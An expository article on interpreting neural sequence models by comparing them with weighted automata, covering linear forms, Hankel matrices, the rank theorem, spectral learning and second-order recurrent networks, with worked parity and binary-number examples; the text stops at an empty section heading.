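# Interpreting neural sequence models by comparing them with weighted automata

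## Finite automata with weights, written as vectors and matrices

Neural sequence models are neural networks that compute an output from a sequence, such as the words of a sentence or the digits of a binary number. Weighted automata are an older device for much the same job. They are finite-state machines with numerical weights on their starting states, transitions and final states, and they use these weights to assign a number to every sequence. Researchers compare the two in the hope of interpreting the networks, because a reader can draw a small automaton as a diagram of circles and arrows and follow its working by hand, whereas a trained network contains many unlabelled numbers.

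An automaton's memory is a named state, such as "odd so far", while a network's memory is a vector, an ordered list of numbers whose entries have no names. Comparing them requires a common format. Any weighted automaton can be rewritten so that its memory is also a vector, and reading an input symbol multiplies that vector by the symbol's matrix.

### Two kinds of memory

A string is a finite sequence of symbols from a fixed finite set, called the alphabet. With the alphabet {0, 1}, 0101 and 11 are strings, and so is the empty string, which has no symbols. The simplest machine that reads strings is the deterministic finite automaton. *Automata in Space* (Llarena, 2024), a study of how small networks solve tasks on binary strings, defines it by an alphabet, a finite set of states, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that gives the next state for every pair of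 current state and symbol. The machine begins in the start state, follows one transition per symbol, and accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state. Its language is the set of strings it accepts.

An automaton with two states, "even" and "odd", can recognize the language of binary strings with an odd number of 1s, known as parity or XOR. It starts in "even", stays in its current state when it reads a 0, switches states when it reads a 1, and accepts if it ends in "odd". However long the string, the automaton stores only whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. Rabin and Scott, in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, found that finite automata that can move back and forth over their input are no more powerful than those that read it once.

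A recurrent network also reads one symbol at a time and carries something forward. Li, Precup and Rabusseau (2020), in *Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning*, give a definition broad enough for most such networks. A recurrent model consists of an initial vector h₀, an update function φ and an output function ψ. At step t it computes

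hₜ = φ(xₜ, hₜ₋₁),

and after the last symbol, at step k, it outputs ψ(hₖ). The vector hₜ is the hidden state: the activations that the network holds after reading the first t symbols, and its only record of them. In the plainest recurrent network, the Elman or "vanilla" network, the update is hₜ = z(Uxₜ + Vhₜ₋₁). Here xₜ is the symbol in one-hot coding, a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Training sets the entries of the matrices U and V, and z is a non-linear function such as the hyperbolic tangent, which acts on each coordinate separately.

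A deterministic automaton fits the same template if its states are also coded as one-hot vectors. If (1, 0) stands for "odd" and (0, 1) for "even", the parity machine moves between these two points in the plane. For deterministic automata this is only a change of notation, but it becomes more than that when the transitions carry numerical weights.

### Weights on paths

A weighted automaton, in the definition of Droste and Kuske, in *Weighted automata*, has a finite set of states, a weight for entering at each state, a weight for leaving at each state, and a weight for every combination of state, symbol and next state. Several transitions with the same symbol may leave one state, so a string can have many paths through the machine. The weight of a path is the entering weight of its first state, times the weights of its transitions, times the leaving weight of its last state. The value of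 a string is the sum over all its paths:

value(x₁…xₙ) = Σ in(q₀) · wt(q₀, x₁, q₁) · … · wt(qₙ₋₁, xₙ, qₙ) · out(qₙ),

where the sum runs over all sequences of states q₀, …, qₙ. A transition that is missing from the diagram has weight 0, and any path through it contributes nothing.

One of Droste and Kuske's examples is an automaton with two states, p and q, that computes the number a binary string denotes. The entering weight of p and the leaving weight of q are 1; the other entering and leaving weights are 0. State p has a loop of weight 1 for each symbol and a transition of weight 1 to q for the symbol 1. State q has a loop of weight 2 for each symbol.

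The string 11 has two paths from p to q. One loops at p on the first symbol and crosses to q on the second, with weight 1 · 1 = 1. The other crosses on the first symbol and loops at q on the second, with weight 1 · 2 = 2. The weights sum to 3, the value of 11 in binary. In general, each path crosses at one of the 1s in the string, and the loops at q then double its weight for every digit that follows, so the path's weight is the place value of that 1.

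If the loops at q weigh 1 instead of 2, the same diagram counts the 1s in the string. If the weights are true and false, with "or" in place of addition and "and" in place of multiplication, it only tests whether the string contains a 1. Droste and Kuske cover all these cases by taking the weights from a semiring. A semiring has an addition and a multiplication that obey the distributive law, but it may lack subtraction and division. Comparisons with neural networks use real weights, including negative ones. When the weights are non-negative, the values can be probabilities of strings. Agarwal and Thakkar (2026), in *Localising Stochasticity in Weighted Automata*, describe the standard case, in which the outgoing weights and the stopping weight at each state add up to one, so one can sample a string one step at a time.

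### The linear form

Adding up paths one by one soon becomes hopeless, because a machine with d states has dⁿ⁺¹ state sequences for a string of length n. The linear form reaches the same sum with n multiplications of a vector by a matrix. Number the states from 1 to d. The entering weights make up the initial vector α and the leaving weights the final vector β. For each symbol x, the matrix A(x) has in row i and column j the weight of going from state j to state i. Then

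value(x₁…xₙ) = βᵀ A(xₙ) … A(x₁) α.

The calculation runs from right to left, so the first symbol's matrix acts on α first. Multiplying by βᵀ at the end means multiplying matching coordinates of β and the resulting vector, then adding the products.

For the binary-number machine, with p as state 1 and q as state 2, α = (1, 0) and β = (0, 1). The matrix A(0) has rows (1, 0) and (0, 2), and A(1) has rows (1, 0) and (1, 2). On the string 11 the calculation goes:

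- after the first 1: A(1)(1, 0) = (1, 1)
- after the second 1: A(1)(1, 1) = (1, 3)
- value: βᵀ(1, 3) = 3

This matches the number from the two paths, and the intermediate vectors show why. *Rational Transductors* (Mohri, 2026), which proposes attaching such a machine to a transformer, interprets coordinate i as the total weight of all paths that carry the symbols read so far and end at state i. After the first 1, one path of weight 1 ends at p and another of weight 1 ends at q. Multiplying by the next matrix extends every path by one step and adds up the weights of the paths that end at each state. Droste and Kuske prove more generally that a function on strings is the behaviour of some weighted automaton if and only if it has a linear form, and that the translation in either direction keeps the same set of states.

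The machine's state vector, which is the vector it holds after reading a prefix, is different from a state. In the binary-number machine, the second coordinate is always the number read so far, because each symbol doubles it and a 1 then adds one. The state vector can therefore take infinitely many values, (1, 0), (1, 1), (1, 2), (1, 3) and so on, although the diagram has only two states. Mohri also points out that the update is deterministic in the vector space even where the diagram offers a choice of transitions. The current vector and the next symbol determine exactly one new vector, as in a recurrent network.

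The weighted automaton is a recurrent model in the sense of Li and colleagues, with h₀ = α, φ(x, h) = A(x)h and ψ(h) = βᵀh. Unlike the Elman network, it has no non-linear function z, and the matrix that multiplies its memory depends on the symbol. The Elman network multiplies its memory by the same matrix V for every symbol, and the symbol only adds a vector.

### Parity and OR

Llarena writes parity in the linear form with α = (0, 1) and β = (1, 0), where the first coordinate stands for "odd" and the second for "even". A(0) is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. A(1) is the swap matrix, with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which turns (a, b) into (b, a).

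The OR language contains the strings with at least one 1. Its linear form differs from parity's only in the matrix A(1), which has rows (1, 1) and (0, 0) and turns (a, b) into (a + b, 0). The first coordinate stands for "a 1 has occurred" and the second for "no 1 yet". Both machines go through the following vectors when reading 0101.

| Read so far | Parity: state vector | Parity: value | OR: state vector | OR: value |
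|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 0 | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 01 | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 010 | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 0101 | (0, 1) | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |

The two machines agree until the second 1, where they differ because their matrices have different squares. The swap matrix squared is the identity, so a second 1 undoes the first. In this machine, the current vector and the last symbol determine the previous vector. The OR matrix squared is the OR matrix again, so a second 1 changes nothing. This matrix has no inverse because it sends both (0, 1) and (1, 0) to (1, 0). Once the state vector is (1, 0), the machine stays in that state, since neither the identity nor the OR matrix changes the vector.

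Much of what a finite memory does combines reversible cycling and irreversible resetting. Mohri's design provides for both. It uses orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of the state vector, for counting and parity. For switching and resets, it uses matrices whose columns are non-negative and each sum to one.

### Joining strings is multiplying matrices

Write A(w) for the product of the matrices of all the symbols in a string w, with the first symbol's matrix on the right. If v follows u, then

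A(uv) = A(v)A(u).

Droste and Kuske prove this from the paths. Any path for uv splits at one state into a path for u followed by a path for v, and its weight is the product of their weights. Matrix multiplication sums these products over all the states where the split can occur. Concatenating strings therefore corresponds exactly to multiplying their matrices, which is why Llarena treats the linear form as a bridge between symbolic and vectorial descriptions.

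A string of any length therefore acts on the memory as one d × d matrix. For parity there are only two such matrices, the identity for strings with an even number of 1s and the swap for the rest. Two strings with the same matrix are interchangeable inside any longer string. For the binary-number machine, if w has n digits and denotes the number m, then A(w) has rows (1, 0) and (m, 2ⁿ), so strings of different lengths always have different matrices.

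The order of symbols matters in that machine. The string 10 has the value 2 and the string 01 has the value 1, because multiplying A(0) and A(1) in different orders gives different products. In parity and OR, the matrices commute. Llarena notes that the order of symbols makes no difference in these tasks and counts this among the reasons they are so easy to model. Success on them is weak evidence about tasks where order matters.

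Matrix products can also be regrouped. To find A(w) for a string of eight symbols, a computer can multiply four pairs of matrices at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair, which takes three rounds instead of seven steps. Mohri's design uses this regrouping to process a sequence in a number of parallel rounds that grows with the logarithm of its length. An Elman network can't regroup its steps this way because it applies a non-linear function between them.

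### How the coding of the answer changes the size

Parity took two dimensions when the outputs were 1 for odd and 0 for even. If the outputs are instead −1 for odd and +1 for even, one dimension is enough, with α = β = A(0) = 1 and A(1) = −1. Each 1 in the input flips the memory's sign, so on 0101 the memory takes the values 1, 1, −1, −1, 1.

If the output must be 0 for strings with an even number of 1s and 1 for strings with an odd number, no one-dimensional machine can compute it. In one dimension, α, β and the matrices are plain numbers. The empty string contains an even number of 1s, so its value βα must be 0. But then the value of the string 1, which is β · A(1) · α, is also 0, when it should be 1.

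A change of coordinates shows what the second dimension is for. We can replace the parity machine's state vector (a, b) with the pair (a + b, b − a). The sum is always 1, and the difference is +1 for even and −1 for odd, so the difference alone is exactly the one-dimensional machine. The 0/1 answer is (1 − difference)/2, and the extra dimension holds the constant 1 in this formula.

The deterministic automaton for the AND language, which contains the strings without a 0, has two states, but Llarena's linear form has only one dimension, with α = β = A(1) = 1 and A(0) = 0. The first 0 in the string sets the memory to zero and it stays there, so the rejecting state needs no coordinate of its own. OR also needs only one dimension if the output is reversed, so that it is 1 when the string contains no 1s and 0 otherwise.

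The minimum number of dimensions depends on the function from strings to numbers, including which numbers represent "yes" and "no", and not on the language alone. Mohri states that a language whose smallest deterministic automaton has n states requires at least n dimensions, but these examples show that this is not true in general. Comparing the size of a network's memory with the size of an automaton therefore requires specifying the numbers for "yes" and "no" first.

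### Two meanings of "linear representation"

Llarena and Mohri call the triple of α, β and the matrices a linear representation, and Droste and Kuske call it a linear presentation. The term "linear form" avoids confusion with the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks encode concepts as directions in their activation space, so that a linear function of the activations can recover a concept. That hypothesis concerns how a vector encodes information at one moment, while the linear form concerns how the vector changes when the next symbol arrives.

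Neither property guarantees the other. The binary-number machine updates its state vector (1, m) by matrix multiplication alone, yet the concept "the number so far is even" has no direction in that space, because even and odd values alternate along the second coordinate and no linear function with a single threshold can separate them. Conversely, an Elman network could store the parity of its input along one direction while updating its hidden state through a nonlinear function, the hyperbolic tangent. Llarena similarly distinguishes computational state, the object of study, from the input features that most current work examines, and adds in a footnote that one can join the two views by treating states as inputs that depend on context.

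### Origins

Researchers have described neural networks as automata since the middle of the twentieth century. Kleene (1951), in *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata*, studied the nerve nets that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed in 1943. Their model neurons fire or stay quiet at discrete moments. A neuron fires if enough of the neurons that excite it, and none of those that inhibit it, fired one moment earlier. Kleene asked what kinds of events in the past input such a net can signal by firing a certain neuron. He set out to show that nerve nets and finite automata can both represent "all and only regular events", which are built from events of fixed duration using alternatives, succession and repetition.

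Kleene's examples include both of the languages above. He describes OR as an input neuron that "fired at some time" and parity as one that fired at an odd number of moments. Neither language depends only on a fixed stretch of recent input. Kleene argued that an organism could not rely only on such a stretch either. If chains of neurons had to pass each stimulus along until it was needed, behaviour at sixty that reflects an experience at ten would require chains of 1.5 × 10¹² neurons.

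The mismatch between vectors and named states hardly arises in these nets, because a net with n all-or-nothing neurons has at most 2ⁿ firing patterns, and each pattern can serve as a state of an automaton. Networks with real-valued activations have no such finite list, so weighted automata are a closer match for them. Droste and Kuske trace both weighted automata and their linear form to Schützenberger's *On the Definition of a Family of Automata* (1961). The Kleene–Schützenberger theorem extends Kleene's result from languages to functions that assign each string a weight.

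## Recovering the vectors and matrices from input-output behaviour

An automaton's linear form is easy to write down from its diagram. A trained network has no such diagram, and often an analyst can at first only feed it strings and record the numbers it returns. If some weighted automaton computes the same function, a finite table of these numbers determines α, β and the matrices up to a choice of coordinates, and standard linear algebra recovers them from the table.

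### A table of prefixes and suffixes

Let f be a function that gives every string a number. Its Hankel matrix H has a row for every prefix p and a column for every suffix s, and the entry where they meet is f(ps), the value of the joined string. The matrix has infinitely many rows and columns, because there are infinitely many strings. One corner of it, for the function that gives a binary string the number it denotes, looks like this:

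| Prefix | Suffix: empty | Suffix: 0 | Suffix: 1 | Suffix: 01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 11 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 13 |

The string 101 appears twice, as 1 followed by 01 and as 10 followed by 1, so both entries must be 5. A string of n symbols appears n + 1 times in the full matrix, once for each place to cut it (Balle, Carreras and colleagues, 2013, *Spectral learning of weighted automata*).

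The rows also have a pattern. If the prefix denotes the number m, its row is m times (1, 2, 2, 4) plus (0, 0, 1, 1). The same holds across the infinite matrix, because appending a suffix of length |s| multiplies m by 2^|s| and adds the number that the suffix denotes:

f(ps) = f(p) · 2^|s| + 1 · f(s).

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of vectors that can be scaled and added to produce every row. Here the rank is 2. Computing f(ps) for any suffix s requires only two numbers from the prefix p, the constant 1 and m, which are the coordinates of the binary-number machine's state vector, (1, m).

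Splitting each string into a prefix p and a suffix s also explains the sizes of the machines for AND and parity. For AND, f is 1 if the string contains no 0 and 0 otherwise, so f(ps) = f(p)f(s). This is a single product, so the rank is 1. For parity, the whole string has an odd number of 1s when exactly one of its parts does. If parity is coded as 0 and 1, then f(ps) = f(p)(1 − f(s)) + (1 − f(p))f(s), and the rank is 2. If it is coded as +1 and −1, f(ps) is a single product and the rank drops to 1.

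### The rank theorem

A weighted automaton with k dimensions can compute a function if and only if the function's Hankel matrix has rank at most k. The theorem comes from *Realizations by stochastic finite automata* (Carlyle and Paz, 1971) and *Matrices de Hankel* (Fliess, 1974).

One direction takes a line of algebra. If f has a linear form with k dimensions, then

f(ps) = βᵀA(s) · A(p)α.

The factor A(p)α is the state vector after the prefix p and depends only on p, while βᵀA(s) depends only on the suffix s. Let P be the matrix whose rows are the state vectors, one for each prefix, and let S be the matrix whose columns are the vectors A(s)ᵀβ, one for each suffix. Then H = PS. Every row of H is a linear combination of the k rows of S, so the rank of H is at most k.

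For the other direction one has to build an automaton from the matrix. Kiefer (2020), in *Notes on Equivalence and Minimization of Weighted Automata*, does this by picking k suffixes c₁, …, cₖ whose columns generate all the other columns. In column-vector notation, the state vector after a prefix p is

v(p) = (f(pc₁), …, f(pcₖ)),

the list of values that the string would have after each of the k continuations. When the next symbol σ arrives, the new first coordinate must be f(pσc₁). This number stands in row p of the column for the suffix σc₁, and that column is a fixed combination of the k chosen ones, with the same coefficients in every row. The coefficients form the first row of A(σ), and the other rows follow in the same way. The column for the empty suffix is a fixed combination too, and its coefficients form β. The initial vector α is v(empty).

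For parity, the suffixes "empty" and 1 suffice. The state vector after a prefix p is (f(p), f(p1)), the current output and the output after one more 1. It starts at (0, 1). Reading a 0 leaves it unchanged, and reading a 1 swaps its entries because f(p11) = f(p). This is the same as Llarena's parity machine, whose "odd" and "even" coordinates are here two predictions about the output.

Carlyle and Paz also related these functions to probabilistic automata, whose weights are probabilities. A function has finite rank if and only if it has the form (b·g(x) + c)·e^(d|x|), where g(x) is the probability that some probabilistic automaton accepts x, and b, c and d are constants. Negative weights therefore add little to what finite machines can compute, though they can make the machines smaller. For example, the one-dimensional parity machine with outputs +1 and −1 has no single-state probabilistic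 counterpart, because a probabilistic automaton with one state accepts every string with the same probability.

The theorem requires weights from a field, such as the real numbers, where one can subtract and divide. *Feasability of Learning Weighted Automata on a Semiring* (2023) points out that the many equivalent definitions of rank over a field are not all equivalent over general semirings. For weights from general semirings, Ferreira, Batz and Silva (2026), in *SMT-Based Active Learning of Weighted Automata*, replace the linear algebra with a constraint solver. The solver looks for an automaton with n states that fits all the values seen so far, and n increases by one whenever none exists. If the search ends, the automaton is as small as possible. They guarantee that the search ends when the set of possible weights is finite.

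### Minimal automata and the choice of coordinates

A minimal automaton for f has as many dimensions as the rank of H. Any larger automaton for f has unnecessary dimensions, such as a coordinate for the rejecting state in a machine for AND. Kiefer's general procedure first restricts the machine to the space that its state vectors span, then removes the directions that don't affect the output after any suffix. The amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of dimensions.

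Even a minimal automaton is not unique, because a change of basis gives different vectors and matrices with the same outputs. For any invertible matrix B, replacing α by Bα, β by (B⁻¹)ᵀβ, and each A(σ) by BA(σ)B⁻¹ turns every state vector v into Bv. The outputs stay the same because each B in the product cancels with a B⁻¹.

Minimal automata for the same function differ in no other way, a result that Kiefer traces to Schützenberger's paper of 1961. Suppose that two minimal machines, with state vectors v(p) and w(p), both compute f. Each gives a factorisation of H into matrices of rank k, and the columns of both left-hand factors span the same space, the column space of H. Hence there is one invertible matrix B with w(p) = Bv(p) for every prefix. Reading one more symbol in each machine gives

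A₂(σ)Bv(p) = w(pσ) = Bv(pσ) = BA₁(σ)v(p).

In a minimal machine the vectors v(p) span the whole space, so A₂(σ)B = BA₁(σ), which is the rule for a change of basis.

A single coordinate of a state vector therefore has no meaning of its own. For parity, replacing (a, b) with (a + b, b − a) turns the swap matrix, with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), into the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, −1). The two matrices represent the same update, although they differ in every entry. Signs, zeros, lengths, angles and the distances between state vectors all depend on the basis. A report that the third coordinate rises with every 1 in the input therefore describes the choice of coordinates as much as the function.

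Other properties are the same in every basis, including the number of dimensions and the eigenvalues of each matrix. Both versions of the parity matrix have eigenvalues 1 and −1, while the OR matrix has 1 and 0, where the 0 means that it maps some different vectors to the same vector. Equations between matrices also hold in every basis. For example, (BAB⁻¹)² = BA²B⁻¹, so a matrix that squares to the identity in one basis does so in all of them. Similarly, two matrices that commute in one basis commute in all of them. Whether two prefixes lead to the same state vector does not depend on the basis either.

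One can also agree on a standard basis. *A Canonical Form for Weighted Automata and Applications to Approximate Minimization* (2015) takes it from the singular value decomposition of the infinite Hankel matrix, which orders the coordinates by their contribution to the matrix. Dropping the last coordinates gives a smaller automaton that computes approximately the same function. The infinite matrix has such a decomposition only if the function's values shrink fast enough as strings get longer, so the method does not work for parity, whose values never shrink.

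### Spectral learning

Spectral learning recovers a linear form from a finite block of the Hankel matrix. Balle and colleagues trace it to two papers from 2009, one by Hsu and colleagues on hidden Markov models and one by Bailly and colleagues on weighted automata. It has four steps:

1. Choose a finite set of prefixes and a finite set of suffixes, each containing the empty string.
2. Fill a table H with the values f(ps) and, for each symbol σ, a table H(σ) with the values f(pσs).
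3. Factorise H = PS, where P has k columns, S has k rows, and k is the rank of H.
4. Take α from the row of P for the empty prefix and β from the column of S for the empty suffix. Compute A(σ) as the transpose of P⁺H(σ)S⁺.

Here P⁺ and S⁺ are pseudo-inverses, which satisfy P⁺P = I and SS⁺ = I. The formula for A(σ) comes from splitting a string in three. For any linear form of f,

f(pσs) = βᵀA(s) · A(σ) · A(p)α,

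and for whole tables this becomes H(σ) = P A(σ)ᵀ S. Multiplying by P⁺ on the left and S⁺ on the right leaves A(σ)ᵀ.

Balle and colleagues prove that any factorisation from step 3 gives an automaton that computes the same function, provided that the finite table has the same rank as the infinite matrix. The factorisation may not be the one belonging to the automaton an analyst has in mind, but two factorisations of that rank differ by an invertible matrix, so the resulting automata differ by a change of basis.

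For parity, the empty string and 1 suffice as both prefixes and suffixes. The values of the empty string, 1 and 11 are 0, 1 and 0, so H has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). H(1), which contains the values of 1, 11, 11 and 111, is the identity. H(0), which contains the values of 0, 01, 10 and 101, equals H.

The simplest factorisation takes P as the identity and S = H. Then α = (1, 0), the first row of P, and β = (0, 1), the first column of S. H is its own inverse, so A(1) is the transpose of H(1)H = H, the swap matrix, and A(0) is the transpose of H(0)H = I. This is the usual parity machine with its coordinates exchanged. Taking P = H and S as the identity instead gives the usual machine, with α = (0, 1) and β = (1, 0).

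The calculation uses eight strings, none longer than three symbols, and determines the output for strings of any length, provided the function has rank 2. The assumption is needed because many other functions agree with parity on those eight strings but differ on others. Comparing two automata of known size is simpler. Kiefer shows that if they have n₁ and n₂ dimensions and compute different functions, they differ on some string of at most n₁ + n₂ − 1 symbols.

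Networks often return several numbers at once, such as a score for each possible next symbol. For such networks, *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (Rabusseau, Li and Precup, 2019) replaces β with a matrix that has one row per output. Each cell of the Hankel table then holds a list of numbers. Writing the lists side by side, with one column for every pair of suffix and output, gives an ordinary matrix whose rank is again the smallest possible dimension.

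### Choosing the strings

If the chosen table has a lower rank than the full matrix, the method fails without warning. One such table for the binary-number function uses the empty string and 1 as prefixes, and the empty string and 0 as suffixes. Appending a 0 doubles the number, so the second column is twice the first and the table has rank 1 instead of 2. The row for the empty prefix is all zeros, so α is zero and the learned machine returns 0 for every string. Replacing the suffix 0 with 1 raises the table's rank to 2, and the method works.

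A function of rank k always has a complete table (one whose rank is also k) with just k rows and k columns, but the right strings are hard to find. Kiefer's results imply that all strings shorter than k symbols always suffice, though there are too many of them. For k = 10 and a binary alphabet, the table would have 1,023 rows. For a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 2.5 billion strings of at most two words.

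In practice researchers choose strings that are frequent in the data. One reason, given by Balle, Quattoni and Carreras (2012) in *Local Loss Optimization in Operator Models*, is that prefixes and suffixes drawn at random from a large enough sample form a complete table with high probability. Llarena, who knew of no guaranteed procedure, tried different choices and kept those that gave the fewest errors on held-out strings.

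Li and colleagues address the size of the table by storing it in compressed form. A table of values for all strings of length n is an array with n indices, one for each position in the string. The linear form expresses each entry as a product of small matrices, one per position, so one can store the matrices in place of the array, in a format called a tensor train. With the tables in this format, their version of spectral learning takes exponentially less time, relative to the size of the table, than the classical one. The saving depends on obtaining the tables already compressed.

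### Noise and small singular values

The factorisation in step 3 usually comes from the singular value decomposition, H = UΛVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the singular values. The factors are P = UΛ and S = Vᵀ. The rank of H is the number of singular values above zero. This calculation needs no starting guess, unlike the older expectation-maximisation method, which improves a guess step by step and can stop at a local optimum.

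When the entries are estimates, the singular values that should be zero become small positive numbers, and the table appears to have too high a rank. Keeping these values causes large errors because the pseudo-inverse of P divides by them. In the AND function, every string of 1s has the value 1, so the table for the prefixes and suffixes "empty" and 1 contains only ones and has rank 1. Suppose that the estimate for the string 11 is 1.01 and the other estimates are exact. The singular values are then about 2.005 and 0.005. A machine that keeps both reproduces every entry of its tables, including the wrong one, and gives a string of twenty 1s the value 1,200. If the analyst discards the smaller singular value, the resulting one-dimensional machine gives this string the value 1.05.

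The analyst must therefore decide which singular values are noise. Llarena discarded those below 10% of the largest, a threshold he chose through preliminary tests. Balle and colleagues recommend trying several dimensions and comparing the results on held-out data. More data helps, since the error of the estimated table shrinks with the square root of the number of sampled strings. *Dimension-free Concentration Bounds on Hankel Matrices for Spectral Learning* (2013) finds that this error depends only weakly on the number of rows and columns, so that computing time is the only good reason to leave data out. However, the known guarantees for the learned automaton depend on the smallest true singular value, so a memory that rarely affects the output is hard to recover.

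Some entries may be missing. In *Spectral Learning of General Weighted Automata via Constrained Matrix Completion*, Balle and Mohri first fill the gaps by solving an optimisation problem and then apply the spectral method. Llarena treats strings missing from the data as outside the language. An analyst who can query a trained network does not have this problem.

### Outputs that are not probabilities

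When f is a probability distribution over strings, the learned automaton can be close to f and still give some strings negative values, and its values need not sum to one. Both problems disappear only in the limit of unlimited data. Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model, requires valid probabilities, so it can't be used to evaluate the learned automaton.

Balle and colleagues met this problem when they trained automata on sequences of part-of-speech tags from 39,832 English sentences. They called the outputs scores and measured how often the highest-scoring tag was wrong. Because whole sentences rarely recur, they filled the table with the average number of times that a short sequence occurs inside a sentence. This function has the same rank as the distribution over sentences. To convert an automaton for the distribution into one for these averages, one adds the matrices of all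 symbols to get A, then replaces α with (I − A)⁻¹α and β with (I − Aᵀ)⁻¹β.

With 45 tags, a model that predicts each tag from the previous one has 46 states when written as an automaton, and it was wrong 69.4% of the time. Spectral learning from single tags, pairs and triples did slightly better with 8 to 11 dimensions, and using tables of longer frequent sequences improved the result further. Spectral learning can therefore compress real data, although these are the error rates of simple models.

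### Singular values or non-negative factors

Singular vectors are perpendicular to each other, so most of them must mix positive and negative entries. For parity, the method has no unique answer, because both singular values of H equal 1 and any pair of perpendicular unit vectors works. One choice gives the swap matrix, and another gives the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, −1).

Llarena instead used non-negative matrix factorisation, which requires the factors P and S to have no negative entries, because he found the weights easier to read. There is good reason to expect this when the underlying machine is probabilistic. As Balle and colleagues explain, an entry of the true P is then the probability that the machine produces a given prefix and ends in a given state, and an entry of S is the probability that it produces a given suffix from that state. Both factors are therefore non-negative,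 and each coordinate stands for a state. For parity, the only non-negative factorisations are the two with an identity matrix, up to a rescaling of the coordinates, and both assign one coordinate to "odd" and one to "even".

A table with negative entries, such as parity with the outputs +1 and −1, has no non-negative factorisation, and a non-negative table of rank k may need more than k columns in P. Balle and colleagues also note that the minimal automaton for a distribution is not always probabilistic. Llarena acknowledges that non-negative factors do not guarantee non-negative weights, because the matrices A(σ) depend on pseudo-inverses, which can contain negative numbers. The factorisation algorithms start from an initial guess, and different guesses can give different answers.

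Selection also helps explain why the automata in Llarena's study are readable. He compared many settings and, among equally accurate automata, preferred the one with the most weights close to −1, 0 or 1. In the parity automaton he selected, ten of the twelve weights were close to one of these values. All minimal automata for parity compute the same outputs, so such weights make an automaton easier to read but are not evidence about the function.

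### Functions with no finite weighted automaton

No finite weighted automaton computes the function that is 1 for strings of the form aⁿbⁿ, some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, and 0 for all others. In the function's Hankel matrix, the entry for the prefix of i a's and the suffix of j b's is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. The rows and columns for i and j from 1 to k therefore form the k × k identity matrix, which has rank k. Since k can be arbitrarily large, the Hankel matrix has infinite rank, whereas that of a finite weighted automaton has finite rank.

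As with parity, the result concerns the function and not the language. Consider a machine with the state vector (1, d, d², m, r), where d is the number of a's minus the number of b's, m is the number of b's, and r is the number of pairs in which a b comes before an a. Every update is linear. For instance, reading an a changes d² to d² + 2d + 1 and r to r + m. The output d² + r is 0 for strings of the form aⁿbⁿ and positive for all others, so five dimensions are enough to separate the language from everything else if 0 means "yes" and any positive number means "no".

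No finite experiment can show that a rank is infinite. The rank of a finite table is only a lower bound, and for any finite list of strings, some automaton returns the right values on all of them. A test of aⁿbⁿ up to n = 100 can show that an automaton with exactly those outputs needs at least 100 dimensions.

Zhao (2026), in *Hankel Submatrices with Bounded Word Length*, studied how large a table resembling the identity matrix can be when a probabilistic automaton has only d states. If the entries off the diagonal must be exactly 0, the table has at most d rows. If they may be as large as some fixed positive tolerance, the largest possible table grows exponentially with d, provided that the prefixes and suffixes are long enough. A large block of measured values with ones on the diagonal and small numbers elsewhere therefore does not prove a large memory. However, Zhao chose the automaton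 and the strings to suit each other, so the result does not give a small approximate machine for aⁿbⁿ.

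## Networks whose hidden state already is a weighted automaton

Some recurrent networks can be read as weighted automata without spectral learning, because their trained weights already are α, β and the transition matrices. These networks update their memory by multiplying it by a matrix that depends only on the current symbol, without applying a non-linear function. Some large language models now use close relatives of these networks as layers.

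### The second-order equivalence

An Elman network adds a term for the input to a term for the previous hidden state. A second-order recurrent network multiplies the two. Its weights form an array T with three indices, and its update is

hₜ[i] = z( Σ T[i, s, j] · xₜ[s] · hₜ₋₁[j] ),

where the sum runs over all input coordinates s and all hidden coordinates j. In the linear version, z leaves its argument unchanged and the output is βᵀhₜ. Rabusseau and colleagues proved that, on one-hot inputs, linear second-order networks with k hidden units compute exactly the same functions as weighted automata with k dimensions.

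The proof is short. If the current symbol is σ, then xₜ[s] is 1 for s = σ and 0 for every other s, so only the terms with s = σ survive:

hₜ[i] = Σⱼ T[i, σ, j] · hₜ₋₁[j].

This is the product of hₜ₋₁ with the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is T[i, σ, j]. The one-hot input selects this matrix, A(σ), as one slice of the array. With h₀ = α, the hidden state after n symbols is A(xₙ) … A(x₁)α, the automaton's state vector, and the network outputs the automaton's value. Conversely, stacking the matrices of any weighted automaton as slices of one array gives a network with the same α and β. For parity, the array has two slices, the identity and the swap matrix.

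The match holds in every coordinate after every symbol, not only in the final output, so spectral learning can also train these networks. Li and colleagues also extend spectral learning to inputs that are not one-hot. For such an input, the network uses a sum of the slices weighted by the input's coordinates. For example, if a bit is 1 with probability p and the input is the vector (1 − p, p), the parity network multiplies its memory by (1 − p) times the identity plus p times the swap matrix. If the bits are independent, its output is the probability that the number of 1s is odd.

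An Elman network without its non-linear function cannot compute every function that a weighted automaton can. In the network hₜ = Uxₜ + Vhₜ₋₁, each symbol adds a term to the output that depends only on the symbol and its distance from the end, so f(00) + f(11) = f(01) + f(10). Parity does not satisfy this equation, because the left side would be 0 and the right side 2. Adding a threshold to the output does not help, because both terms on the right would have to be above it and both terms on the left below it, and the two sums would then differ.

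Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito (2026), in *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning*, prove that any Moore machine, a deterministic automaton with an output at each state, can be written as x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bμ(t), the equation of a classic state space model. This seems to contradict the claim above, but the input vector μ contains every product of a state coordinate and a symbol coordinate. It therefore includes the current state, which makes the model a second-order network in another notation. A is the identity, and the column of B for state i and symbol σ subtracts the old state's one-hot vector and adds the new one's.

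### Input switched affine networks

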